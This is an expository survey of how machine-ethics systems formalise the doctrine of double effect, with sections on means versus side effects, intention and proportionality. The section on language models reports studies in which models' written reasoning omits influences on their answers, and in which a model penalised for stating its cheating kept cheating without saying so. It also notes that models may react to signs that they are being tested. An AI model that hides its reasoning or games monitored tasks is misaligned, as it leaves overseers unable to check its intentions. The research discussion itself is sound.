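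Their trolley model divides the tracks into numbered sections. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, with five people on section 4, one person on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker on a bridge. Both throwing the switch and pushing the onlooker are available in this one situation. The output for the push, as Berreby and colleagues print it, describes the following sequence:

1. At time 0, the agent pushes the onlooker on to section 2, and the train runs to section 1.
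2. At time 1, the train runs to section 2.
3. At time 2, the train crashes into the onlooker. The crash has priority over running on, so the train goes no further.
4. The crash ends the onlooker's life. It also prevents a crash with the five people on section 4.
5. The push is impermissible.

The program infers that one crash prevents the other. Berreby and colleagues contrast this with an earlier trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. One rule in that program labelled a killing intentional if a human being stopped the train and died. Another rule, for the side track, labelled the killing unintentional, and a third forbade intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer made the moral distinction in advance and gave the program only the labels. Each new case also requires a new program, and the rule's conditions don't explain why the killing is intentional.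 Much the same objection applies to the ONERA model.

Tracing events has an advantage in the boat case because the throw kills the man and the sinking never happens, so there is no rival cause of his death. But the program still has to represent some events that never happen. For example, it has to represent the crash with the five in order to record that something prevented it.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, replace such labels with counterfactual questions, using a method from Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation. In their opening example, lightning strikes a dry forest and a fire breaks out. To find out whether the fire would have occurred without the lightning, the program first infers background conditions, such as the dryness of the forest, from what it has observed. It then removes the lightning, holds the background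 conditions fixed, and works out what follows.

The same procedure can sort means from side effects. In the footbridge case, a program would hold fixed the runaway trolley and the five people on the track, suppose that the trolley had not hit the man, and conclude that the five would have died, so hitting him was a means of saving them. Pereira and Saptawijaya leave out the probabilities in Pearl's method, arguing that people often do not have them and do not calculate them when making moral judgements. Their logic also has a third truth value, "undefined", for facts the program does not know. They aim to express verdicts that philosophers have already argued for, and do not claim to defend double effect or resolve the dilemmas.

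Researchers disagree about how much of double effect needs counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) holds that a full formalisation requires them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left a further condition for later work, that the agent would rather not have been in a situation where it had to act. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia used a modified event calculus for a range of ethical theories in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. They then took up counterfactuals as well in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018).

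### The drone that shields civilians

In the drone dilemma, the ONERA model forbids the drone to sacrifice itself for the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues enter a link from "drone destroyed" to "humans safe", on the grounds that the destruction of the drone is what preserves the humans:

drone destroyed ⊢ F(humans safe)

If the drone gives itself up to save the civilians, a negative fact induces a positive one, so the decision breaks the rule on means. Continuing with the mission passes the rule because the harm to the civilians does not help the drone to stay undamaged, destroy the launcher or protect the factory. A machine that follows double effect in this form must not give itself up to save people, but it may be allowed to let them come to harm, depending on how it assesses proportion.

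The researchers are uneasy about this result. In both articles they ask whether we should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. They conclude that a machine should consult more than one ethical theory.

The removal test also classifies the drone's loss as a means. The harm is "the drone is destroyed", so the program deletes every statement that mentions the drone. Without them, the missile reaches the supply shed and the civilians are no longer safe.

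This verdict is less informative than it looks, because the drone is both the agent and the thing harmed, so deleting it also deletes everything it does. For example, a firefighter might burn his hand while carrying a child out of a house. The burn does nothing to save the child, but if the program deletes every statement about the firefighter, nobody carries the child out, so the burn counts as a means. The removal test will classify almost any harm that agents suffer during a rescue as a means, whether or not the harm helps.

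*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) accepts that double effect cannot account for self-sacrifice and works with an augmented version of the principle. One possible amendment would exempt harms that fall only on the agent. It would allow the destruction of the drone as a means, but the danger to the factory, which falls on others, would still count when the program weighs harm against good.

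In HERA, the verdict depends on which equations the modeller writes. Two sets are plausible. In both, the drone blocks the missile if it interposes itself and is lost if it blocks the missile. The sets differ in what makes the civilians safe. We assume that losing the drone has negative utility, the civilians' safety has positive utility, and the blocking itself has zero utility.

| | Safety depends on blocking | Safety depends on loss |
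|---|---|---|
| Missile blocked | drone interposes | drone interposes |
| Drone lost | missile blocked | missile blocked |
| Civilians safe | missile blocked | drone lost |
| Result of interposing | blocked, lost, safe | blocked, lost, safe |
| Result with the loss forced to be false | blocked, not lost, safe | blocked, not lost, not safe |
| Role of the loss | side effect | means |

If the model makes the civilians' safety depend on blocking, they stay safe when the program cancels the loss of the drone. The loss is therefore not a but-for cause of their safety, and the decision satisfies HERA's condition on means. If the model makes their safety depend on the loss, cancelling the loss puts them back in danger. A negative consequence then causes a positive one, so HERA forbids the decision. Both models predict the same actual events, so observing an ordinary interception could not show which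 is right.

The left-hand model is better on physical grounds, though, and it permits the sacrifice that the ONERA model forbids. The right-hand model implies that if the drone blocked the missile and somehow survived, the civilians would come to harm. That is hard to believe, since a drone with better armour would protect them just as well. The right-hand model makes sense only if we take the drone's survival as a sign that the missile missed it and flew on.

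Philosophers have long argued over a human version of this case, in which a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to protect his comrades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of double effect distinguish his act from suicide by saying that he intends to shield the others and merely foresees his own death. On this view, his body absorbs the blast and his death is a further result, as in the left-hand model.

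Shelly Kagan objects by imagining that somebody else shoves the soldier onto the grenade. Nobody would accept that the person who shoved him intended only to shield the others and merely foresaw the harm. But the soldier's body protects his comrades by the same causal route whether he jumps or somebody shoves him. If the harm is a means when he is shoved, it is also a means when he jumps, and double effect cannot explain why he may jump.

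The objection carries over to HERA. The left-hand model also fits the footbridge, with the man in place of the drone and the trolley in place of the missile:

- trolley blocked := push
- man dies := trolley blocked
- five die := not (trolley blocked)

If the program sets the man's death to false, his body still blocks the trolley and the five still live, so his death counts as a side effect. HERA therefore permits a bystander to push him, unless the modeller has given the push itself a negative utility. The same equations permit a drone to sacrifice itself.

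Most people see an obvious difference between the two cases, because the soldier gives up his own life and the man on the footbridge has no say. None of these equations can express that difference. Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation that their models do not represent agents explicitly, so a principle cannot depend on whether the person harmed also benefits from the action. For the same reason, the condition on means cannot distinguish harm that agents accept for themselves from harm they impose on others.

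### The problem of closeness

The two versions of the footbridge case are an instance of the problem of closeness, which Foot raised in 1967. In her example, a fat man in a party of cave explorers is stuck in the mouth of the cave, the water is rising, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they intend only to blow him into pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this argument, but would find it hard to explain how close a harm must be to the agent's aim before it counts as part of that aim.

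Jonathan Bennett extended this argument in his Tanner Lectures, published in 1981. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they then came back to life, his plan would have succeeded just as well. Strictly speaking, their deaths are no more a means than the deaths that the tactical bomber foresees, so the standard example no longer illustrates double effect.

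The tests described so far have the same problem. The removal test works for the footbridge and the terror bomber, because both plans need the victims to be there. It does not work for Foot's cave. If the program deletes the man, the exit is clear and the others walk out, so the test classes blowing him up as a side effect. The but-for test applies to whichever variable the modeller has marked as the harm. If that variable is "dead", Bennett's argument holds in full.

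A common reply is to count a harm as a means if it is inseparable from the means. Nobody can survive being blown to pieces, so on this view anyone who intends the explosion also intends the death. But defenders of double effect traditionally permit a surgeon to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman, although the fetus will die, and forbid an abortion to save a woman's life. The fetus's death is inseparable from removing the womb too, so the reply would make it a means in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it is hard to see why the death should be a side effect in one operation and a means in the other, and that no clear solution has emerged.

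Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether they are harmed at least partly because of it. He calls harming people in this way direct agency, and his test replaces the question of whether the agent intends the harm. The harm itself does not have to be useful, so the footbridge case still counts even though the man could in theory stop the trolley and live, and terror bombing still counts even though civilians who only seemed dead would serve the bomber's purpose.

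Quinn's definition could be approximated in HERA by assigning a negative utility to the involvement as well as to the death. Being struck by a trolley is bad for a person even if he survives. In the footbridge model with three equations, "trolley blocked" would then be a negative consequence and a but-for cause of the five people's survival, so HERA would forbid the push. But the same change would also make the missile's impact on the drone and the blast that the soldier absorbs forbidden means. This is less of a problem for Quinn than for HERA, because he holds only that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, while HERA's condition on means forbids the action whatever the benefit.

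One could also accept the narrow reading, on which the explorers do not intend the man's death, and forbid the explosion for some other reason. In HERA or the ONERA model, that would mean rating the act as bad in itself. The verdict would then come from a rating that somebody had entered by hand rather than from the condition on means.

Once the variables in a causal graph are fixed, the program can calculate whether the good would have come about without the harm, and two people who disagree about the result can check the equations. But the graph does not determine which variables to use, and that choice can change the result. The harm is a means if the modeller writes "man struck and killed" as a single variable, but the death is a side effect if the modeller separates being struck from being killed, which describes the physics more accurately. Berreby and colleagues' program avoids the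 split because its basic unit is the event, and a single crash both kills the onlooker and saves the five, though somebody still had to decide to treat the crash as one event.

Modellers may not make this choice neutrally. The psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Readers who say that this agent intended the workman's death, but that the bystander in the usual trolley case only foresees the one death, are describing the same causal structure in two ways. If modellers do the same, they will draw the graph that makes a harm a means when they already think the act is wrong, and the program's verdict will just reflect their opinion. A partial safeguard would be to run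 the test on both graphs and have the program report any case where the verdict changes.

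## Defining what the machine intends

The tests for means check how events depend on one another, whereas Mangan's second condition requires the agent to intend the good effect and not the bad one. Bonnemains and colleagues leave this condition out. Their formula forbids harm as a means but not as an end. They justified the omission in 2016 by assuming that nobody designs the agent to do evil. In 2018 they noted that their formalism does not involve intention "(yet)" and assumed that the agent never wishes for a negative fact.

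The assumption excludes cases that double effect should cover. Suppose two operators order the drone to continue its mission. One wants to protect the ammunition factory, and the other wants the civilians dead. Both orders get the same verdict under the ONERA model. The researchers want their robot to share decisions with a person, so a harmful intention could come from the person even if the robot has none.

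Their definitions also make harmful wishes hard to detect. A fact is negative if it is undesirable for the agent, so an agent that wanted the civilians dead would class their deaths as positive. The rule on means applies only to negative facts, so it would not cover these deaths. To detect such an agent, a program needs a list of harms that does not depend on the agent's wishes, and a separate record of what the agent is trying to bring about.

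### A logic with an operator for intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord provide both. A utility function tells their program which effects are good or bad, and a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus represents the agent's state of mind. It adds operators for mental states and obligations to the event calculus. Four of them matter most here:

- **B**(a, t, φ): agent a believes at time t that φ is true.
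- **K**(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ is true.
- **I**(a, t, φ): agent a intends at time t that φ be true.
- **O**(a, t, σ, φ): at time t, agent a ought to bring about φ if the situation is σ.

With these operators, a program can represent a harm that the agent foresees but does not intend. The program contains a statement that the agent believes the person on the side track will die, but no statement that the agent intends the death.

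Ordinary logic cannot safely treat "knows" or "intends" like any other relation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of a detective who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. Because Moe owns the knife, ordinary logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", which yields the false conclusion that the detective knows the killer is Moe. The same substitution fails for intention. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not intend to marry his mother.

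Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this mistake by alternating between two kinds of reasoning. Before it uses ordinary logic, it replaces every statement about a mental state or obligation with a single symbol, so that nothing inside the statement can change. It then restores the statements and applies the special rules for the operators. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord criticise the logic programs of Berreby and colleagues and of Pereira and Saptawijaya for lacking this protection. But in their own trolley cases each person has only one name, so the problem does not arise there.

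Their definition of double effect has four conditions. In the table, Γ is the background knowledge, α the action, g a good effect and b a bad one. ⊢ means that the program can prove the statement on the right from what is on the left, and ⊬ means that it cannot. The table omits an extra negation that appears in the printed version of F1.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ **O**(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
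| F2 | The net utility exceeds a threshold | Γ ⊢ net utility of α > γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | Γ ⊢ **I**(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some g |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ **I**(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every b |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every b and g |

The sign ▷ stands for "is a means to". The program tests for this relation by removing the entities involved in the harm. The full versions of F3a and F3b also count preventing something bad as a good effect, and ending something good as a bad one.

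F3a has a further requirement, stated only in the prose, that F2 must still hold after the program discards every good effect except the intended one. If somebody diverts a trolley onto a man to protect a parked car and unintentionally saves five people, their lives cannot help to justify the act.

The two halves of the third condition have different standards of proof. F3a requires the program to prove that the agent has a good intention, while F3b requires only that the program cannot prove that the agent has a bad one. If nothing is known about an agent's intentions, the agent fails F3a and passes F3b. An agent with one known good intention and hidden bad ones passes both.

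### From an obligation to an intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not type in the agent's intention directly. The program derives it from an obligation with a rule that, in their trolley cases, amounts to

**K**(a, t, σ), **B**(a, t, **O**(a, t, σ, φ)), **O**(a, t, σ, φ) ⊢ **I**(a, t, φ)

If the agent knows it is in situation σ, believes it ought to bring about φ in that situation, and really ought to do so, then it intends φ. The rule describes an ideally dutiful agent. People often believe they ought to do something without intending to do it.

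Someone still has to supply the agent's obligation. In the simulations, the background knowledge states that the agent ought to save both people on the main track. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive this from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell human subjects explicitly whom to save.

Both simulations put two people on the main track instead of the usual five, at positions 4 and 5. In the switch case, a third person stands at position 3 on the side track, and the agent can divert the trolley when the trolley reaches position 3 on the main track. In the footbridge case, the agent can push the third person onto position 3 of the main track. Each death has a utility of −1.

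| | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Passes | Fails |
| Verdict on the action | Permitted | Not permitted |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took another 0.57 seconds in total. Both actions passed these conditions, and the verdicts differ only because of F4.

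The conditions on intention therefore do not distinguish the two cases. The agent that pushes the man passes F3b because its only intention, derived from its obligation, is that the two people not die. Yet most defenders of double effect would say that someone who pushes the man to stop the trolley intends at least that the trolley hit him.

The program fails to detect this because the calculus has no rule by which an agent that intends an end also intends the means. Its rules for belief and knowledge are much stronger, since an agent believes whatever follows from its other beliefs. A similar rule for intention would be too strong, because the agent would intend every consequence it foresaw, including the death on the side track, and would fail F3b in the switch case as well. The calculus would need an intermediate rule, under which an agent that intends an end also intends the steps it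 relies on to reach it, but not the by-products of those steps. Applying such a rule requires identifying those steps, which raises the question of what counts as a means again.

### Triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that agents may sometimes rely on a harm without intending it. Her principle of triple effect forbids acting *in order to* bring about a harm but can permit acting *because* a harm will occur.

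Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* uses the loop case to illustrate harm as a means. A bystander can divert a trolley heading for five people onto a side track that leads back to the main track, where it would still hit them. A heavy man is standing on the side track, and hitting him will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. If he were not there, diverting the trolley would save nobody. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving the five, so double effect forbids the diversion.

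On Kamm's account, the bystander diverts the trolley to stop it from running straight into the five. This creates a second threat, that the trolley will come round the loop and hit them. The man's presence on the loop removes this second threat, so the bystander has a reason to act that he would lack if the loop were empty. He acts because the trolley will hit the man, not in order to make it hit him. To show the difference, Pereira and Saptawijaya imagine a bystander who diverts the trolley onto an empty loop and then shoves a man into its path. The doctrine of triple effect forbids this, because the only purpose of the shove is to get the man hit.

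Pereira and Saptawijaya cite experiments by John Mikhail in which people generally judged the diversion in the loop case impermissible, but they also cite Michael Otsuka's report that most moral philosophers find it permissible. They programmed both principles to explain the two verdicts.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their definition of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through the condition on means. Any act that meets all their conditions would also meet a weaker principle that drops F4. But F1 to F3 alone are not Kamm's principle. They would permit the bystander to divert the trolley in the loop case, as Kamm does, but they would also permit him to push the man off the footbridge, since that act failed only F4. Kamm's principle forbids the push. To express her principle, the calculus would have to represent the bystander's reasons for choosing an act as well as the result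 he wants.

### An agent that would rather not act

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list a fifth condition but do not formalise it. If an act has bad effects, the agent must prefer that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. They take the condition from the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian and argue that it does not follow from the other four, none of which concerns what the agent would want in other circumstances. Checking it would require computationally hard reasoning about such circumstances. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) still leaves it for future work.

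They summarise the condition as the action being unavoidable, but this is a different requirement. A reluctant agent may have overlooked a harmless alternative, and an agent may be glad to act even when it has no alternative.

Such a preference also probably shows little about the act. In an example from Roughley's *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a terrible hangover. She would not choose the hangover in other circumstances, but she would not always choose to get drunk either, and neither fact changes what she chose this time. Roughley concludes that saying she merely foresees the hangover is too weak, because she has accepted it as part of a package. The calculus has operators for believing that a harm will occur and for intending it, but none for accepting it.

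Some versions of double effect require the agent to look for a less harmful way of achieving the same good, and a program could check this requirement more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the requirement to regret, since agents who regret causing harm will tend to avoid or reduce it.

### Lists, goals and counterfactuals

HERA handles intention more simply than the calculus does. The modeller lists the agent's intended consequences, and the program checks that list against the utilities. The list is easy to read, but its accuracy depends on the modeller. Roughley recalls Pascal's complaint that the Jesuits could make almost any act permissible by redirecting the agent's intention. In HERA, a modeller could do this by deleting a harmful consequence from the list, although some harmful acts would still fail the separate condition on means.

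In a planning program, the intention can be taken from the goal. The planner starts with a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that this makes the agent's intention trivial to identify. But a goal such as "the five are alive" doesn't specify whether the planner also intends the intermediate steps, so this approach has the same gap as the trolley simulations.

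*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses causal models to calculate what an agent intends from its beliefs, its utilities and the alternatives open to it. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Sometimes an alternative would have been at least as good only if several outcomes were guaranteed together. The agent then intends to affect all of them, provided that no smaller group of them would have been enough.

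In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Suppose that a human death is worth −10 to both cars, and that a dog's death is worth −1 to the first car and +1 to the second. The table shows what each car would get by steering towards the human instead of the dog, if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

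| Guaranteed outcome | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| The human survives | 0 | 0 |
| The dog dies | −11 | −9 |
| The human survives and the dog dies | −1 | +1 |

Once the human's survival is guaranteed, the first car does better by steering away from the dog (0 against −1), so it intended only to save the human. The second car still does better by hitting the dog (+1 against 0). Steering away is equally good only if the dog's death is guaranteed too, so the second car intended both the human's survival and the dog's death.

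The test can also identify means as intended. Suppose every death is worth −1 and the footbridge case is modelled so that the five people's survival depends directly on the man's death. If his death were guaranteed, the five would live without a push, and doing nothing would be as good as pushing. By this test, the agent therefore intended his death. But if the modeller makes their survival depend on his body blocking the trolley, guaranteeing his death does not save them, and the agent did not intend it. The problem of closeness therefore affects definitions of intention as well as means.

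Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this idea for machine-learning systems. They define an outcome as intended if it is among the reasons for the agent's choice. One can test this by securing the outcome in some other way and checking whether the agent would choose differently. They connect intention with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. They also use the definition to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement-learning agents from how they behave.

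### What a system has to expose

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the two cars to argue that a utility function alone does not determine intentions. They suppose that the cars have the same utility function and available actions, yet only the first complies with double effect. A checker normally has a utility function that records how good or bad the effects are, and a car's own preferences need not match it. This is a reply to the possible objection that the second car's preference for dead dogs should appear in its utilities, as it does in the table.

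Their other argument does not depend on this. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few rational people intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Intention therefore depends at least on a result's utility and the perceived chance of success, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard how the two combine as an open research question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is compatible with this, since it uses the agent's beliefs and alternatives as well as its utilities.

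To check whether any system complies with double effect, then, one needs access to more than its behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the minimum a "gray box" requirement. At any time, a checker must be able to establish

1. what the system intends or does not intend, and
2. what it is forbidden to do.

A planner meets the first requirement because it has a goal. A system that only maximises a reward does not meet it, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest giving such a system explicit goal states as well. A complete black box cannot be verified. One could ask it to state its intentions, but the check would then depend on its answer being truthful.

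Bringsjord and colleagues apply the same requirement to people. They propose an AI that locks any gun whose use would be unethical. In one simulation, it locks an attacker's gun, and in another, it applies double effect and lets the police shoot an attacker, which saves four officers. On an ordinary laptop, the proofs took less than one second and three seconds respectively. The researchers told the program the intentions it needed to know, but a real system would have to work out what an armed stranger intended before he fired.

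### Language models and stated reasons

A checker cannot simply look up a trained language model's goal, because developers can inspect every number in the network but none is labelled as an intention. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text could satisfy the first requirement if it reliably reflected what drives the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent, so for both models the text usually left out something that had affected the result.

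Models can easily use hints of this kind without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is hard enough to need written steps. This is encouraging for applying double effect, because a complicated harmful plan is more likely to appear in the text than a simple bias, though a plan as short as pushing a man off a bridge might not appear.

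Training can also make the text less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it was going to. When they penalised these statements, the model learned to cheat without making them. A developer who wanted a model to pass F3b might accidentally do the same, training away statements of bad intentions but not the behaviour.

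These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the difficulty for the formal test does not depend on the exact figures. Under F3b, a system passes unless the program can prove that it has a bad intention, so a model that reveals nothing passes. If the program also accepts the model's own statement that it intends some good, the model passes F3a too. A stricter version would require proof that the agent does not intend the harm, but a language model's written reasoning could rarely provide that.

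In the counterfactual test, an experimenter could tell a model that someone else has already secured the result it seems to be pursuing, and see whether it still chooses the harmful act. This test does not depend on what the model writes. The results can mislead, however, because the model may not treat the experimenter's claim as true, or may respond to signs that it is being tested. A model can also behave consistently in the tested situations and differently in others.

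### Whether intention affects permissibility

Defining what a machine intends would be unnecessary if intention had no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Thomson argued that it has none in *Self-Defense* (1991), using the example of a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. Thomson thought it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, because he needs facts about the factory, the hospital and the war, which he can't learn by examining his own intentions.

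In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argues that intention does not have the general role in permissibility that double effect gives it, though he allows some exceptions, such as acts whose value depends on the attitude they express. He explains that the opposite view is tempting because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how somebody decided. An agent's intentions matter greatly for criticism because they show which considerations he took seriously, so it is easy to mistake a fault in his reasoning for a reason why the act was impermissible.

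According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the second car does not comply with double effect if it hits the dog. But if it avoids the dog, it hits the human, so a passenger or pedestrian would surely want it to hit the dog, whatever it likes. The principle is supposed to guide the car's choice, yet it seems to rule out the right choice merely because the car has a nasty motive.

Some defenders of double effect have responded by changing the principle so that an act is permissible if an agent *could* perform it with a good intention, whatever the actual agent intends. The second car may then hit the dog because the first car could do so for a good reason. But the same act can usually be done with a bad intention too. If a possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, it is unclear why a possible bad one is not enough to make it impermissible, and accepting both rules would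 make the same act both permissible and impermissible.

Another reply draws on Aquinas. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes his claim that moral acts "take their species according to what is intended", so intention helps determine what kind of act someone performs. Roughley interprets the first of the four conditions similarly. Every act is morally neutral when considered only as a movement of the hand, so "the act itself" must mean the act as the agent intends it. If this is right, leaving out intention also affects the condition on the act. The effect is hard to see in the formal models because the modeller has already decided whether to call the act "moving the switch" or "killing one person".

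A more practical reply is that an intention affects what the agent does next. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), imagines that the two bombers are considering a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the children near the target. The terror bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, but the other bomber has no such reason to. Scanlon can accept this, since he agrees that intentions help to predict behaviour. But he would say that the terror bomber's conduct is wrong because of what he is likely to do, and that his intention is evidence of it.

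Roughley rejects double effect too, but he shows that dropping intention while keeping a purely causal condition on means is risky. Suppose a pilot bombs an arms depot to shorten the war and accepts that children nearby will die. The enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The deaths are therefore a means to peace, although the pilot never planned on this, so the causal condition forbids the bombing. The condition would not have forbidden the bombing if the deaths had achieved nothing. Roughley finds this absurd. He thinks the condition on means makes sense only if it concerns the agent's plan, in which case the condition on intention already covers it. The ONERA model instead removes intention and keeps the causal condition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's F4 can avoid the worst of this problem if Γ contains only what the agent knows, because the pilot could not have known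 why the enemy would surrender.

The simulations show that a formal test would lose nothing on the standard trolley cases by dropping F3a and F3b. But it could no longer rule out harm that an agent wants for its own sake, such as the dog's death, because that harm need not be a means to anything. It would also fail to distinguish a rescuer from someone whose harmful act happens to save lives.

These are differences between agents more than between single acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a stronger check that applies their conditions to everything an agent might do at any time. Under this check, a harmful intention matters even on Scanlon's view, because it predicts later harm. An engineer could therefore permit the second car to hit the dog but refuse to allow the car back on the road afterward.

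## Proportionality as an ordering of harms and goods

A car that hits a dog to spare a person easily meets the last condition of double effect, because hardly anyone would consider the dog's death worse than the person's. Most harms and goods are harder to compare. Before a program can check for a "proportionately grave reason", somebody has to specify which harms are small enough to accept for which goods, and what to do when an act has several of each.

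### Lower or close importance

Bonnemains and colleagues began in 2016 by distinguishing several uses of the word "proportional". Setting traps is a proportional response to cockroaches in a house, but dropping an atomic bomb on the house is not. Two buyers may disagree about whether a price is proportional to the goods. The loss of one human life is easy to compare with the loss of several. Double effect requires comparing the loss of one life with the *saving* of several, and how to do this is less clear because one is a harm and the other a good.

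The ONERA model makes it with a relation between facts, written here as f ≲ g. It means that f is proportional to g, in the sense that the importance of f is lower than or close to the importance of g. Importance depends on the context and on the agent. The relation has three properties:

- It is reflexive, so every fact is proportional to itself. The most equivalent response to a slap is another slap.
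- It is transitive. If a lie is proportional to a theft and a theft to a murder, then a lie is proportional to a murder.
- It is not symmetric. Hitting someone who threatens you with a gun is proportional, but threatening someone with a gun because they hit you is not. (It is not asymmetric either, since two facts of close importance are proportional to each other.)

All these examples compare one harm with another, and two of them are about responding to an attack. The double-effect rule compares harms with goods, so it uses the properties differently. It never uses reflexivity directly, because no fact can be both positive and negative. Transitivity is useful because it lets the program infer comparisons that nobody entered. For example, if a broken leg is proportional to a death, and one death is proportional to the survival of five people, then a broken leg is proportional to their survival.

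"Lower or close" is not transitive on the most natural reading. Suppose each fact has a number for its importance, and two facts are close if their numbers differ by at most 0.1. Then 1.2 is close to 1.1, and 1.1 is close to 1.0, but 1.2 is neither lower than 1.0 nor close to it. This problem does not arise in the ONERA examples because a lie, a theft and a murder are too far apart in importance for any two of them to be close.

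If the program assumes transitivity anyway, then given enough intermediate facts, it will infer that a harm of importance 10 is proportional to a good of importance 1. Ninety steps of 0.1 are enough to get from 1 to 10.

A modeller could repair the relation in several ways. One is to drop "or close" and require the harm to be no more important than the good, which is transitive but makes the verdict depend on tiny differences. Another is to sort facts into bands, which also restores transitivity but separates some facts that are nearly equal. If the program rounds to the nearest tenth, 1.04 and 1.06 fall in different bands, while 1.06 and 1.14 fall in the same band although they are further apart. A third is to keep the tolerance and give up transitivity. The mathematician R. Duncan Luce studied such orderings in 1956, using the example of cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of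 sugar. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can taste it between the first and the last. This option fits the word "close" best, but the program can no longer infer new comparisons by chaining old ones, so somebody has to supply either every comparison or the numbers.

### From single facts to sets

Most acts have more than one good or bad effect, so the relation has to extend from single facts to sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues adapt two aggregation criteria from 1993 work on preferences between sets of assumptions. Let F be the set of harms and G the set of goods.

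- **Each-for-one:** for every harm f in F, there is a good g in G such that f ≲ g.
- **One-for-each:** for every good g in G, there is a harm f in F such that f ≲ g.

The 2016 article illustrates proportionality with Sam, who wants a candy. He can steal it, buy it, or kill the seller and take it. He considers guilt, but not punishment, proportional to a candy. Having no money left is proportional to the candy and to the lollipop that the seller gives him as a bonus. Neither jail nor a life without candy is proportional to one candy.

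| Sam's decision | Harms | Goods | Each-for-one | One-for-each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | Guilt, punishment | Candy | Fails | Passes |
| Buy | No money left | Candy, lollipop | Passes | Passes |
| Kill the seller | Jail, no more candy ever | Candy | Fails | Fails |

Stealing passes one-for-each because the candy needs only one harm proportional to it, and guilt is enough. It fails each-for-one because no good is important enough to cover the punishment. The harms listed for killing the seller leave out his death because the example includes only what Sam would mind.

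One-for-each has a serious flaw, which a small change to this example reveals. Suppose that killing the seller also leaves Sam with sticky fingers, a harm he considers proportional to a candy. The killing now passes because the candy has a proportional harm. It would still pass if Sam added the seller's death to the list, because under this criterion an extra harm can never make an act less proportional. An extra good, however, can make an act less proportional. Buying the candy fails if the seller also gives Sam something so trivial that having no money left is not proportional to it.

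The criterion does worse on acts with only one kind of effect. If an act does only harm, G is empty and the criterion holds automatically, because there is no good to match. If an act does only good, the criterion fails, because there is no harm to match with the good. A program would therefore have to exclude such acts before applying one-for-each. Arguably, a principle about double effects does not apply to them anyway, but the formula does not exclude them.

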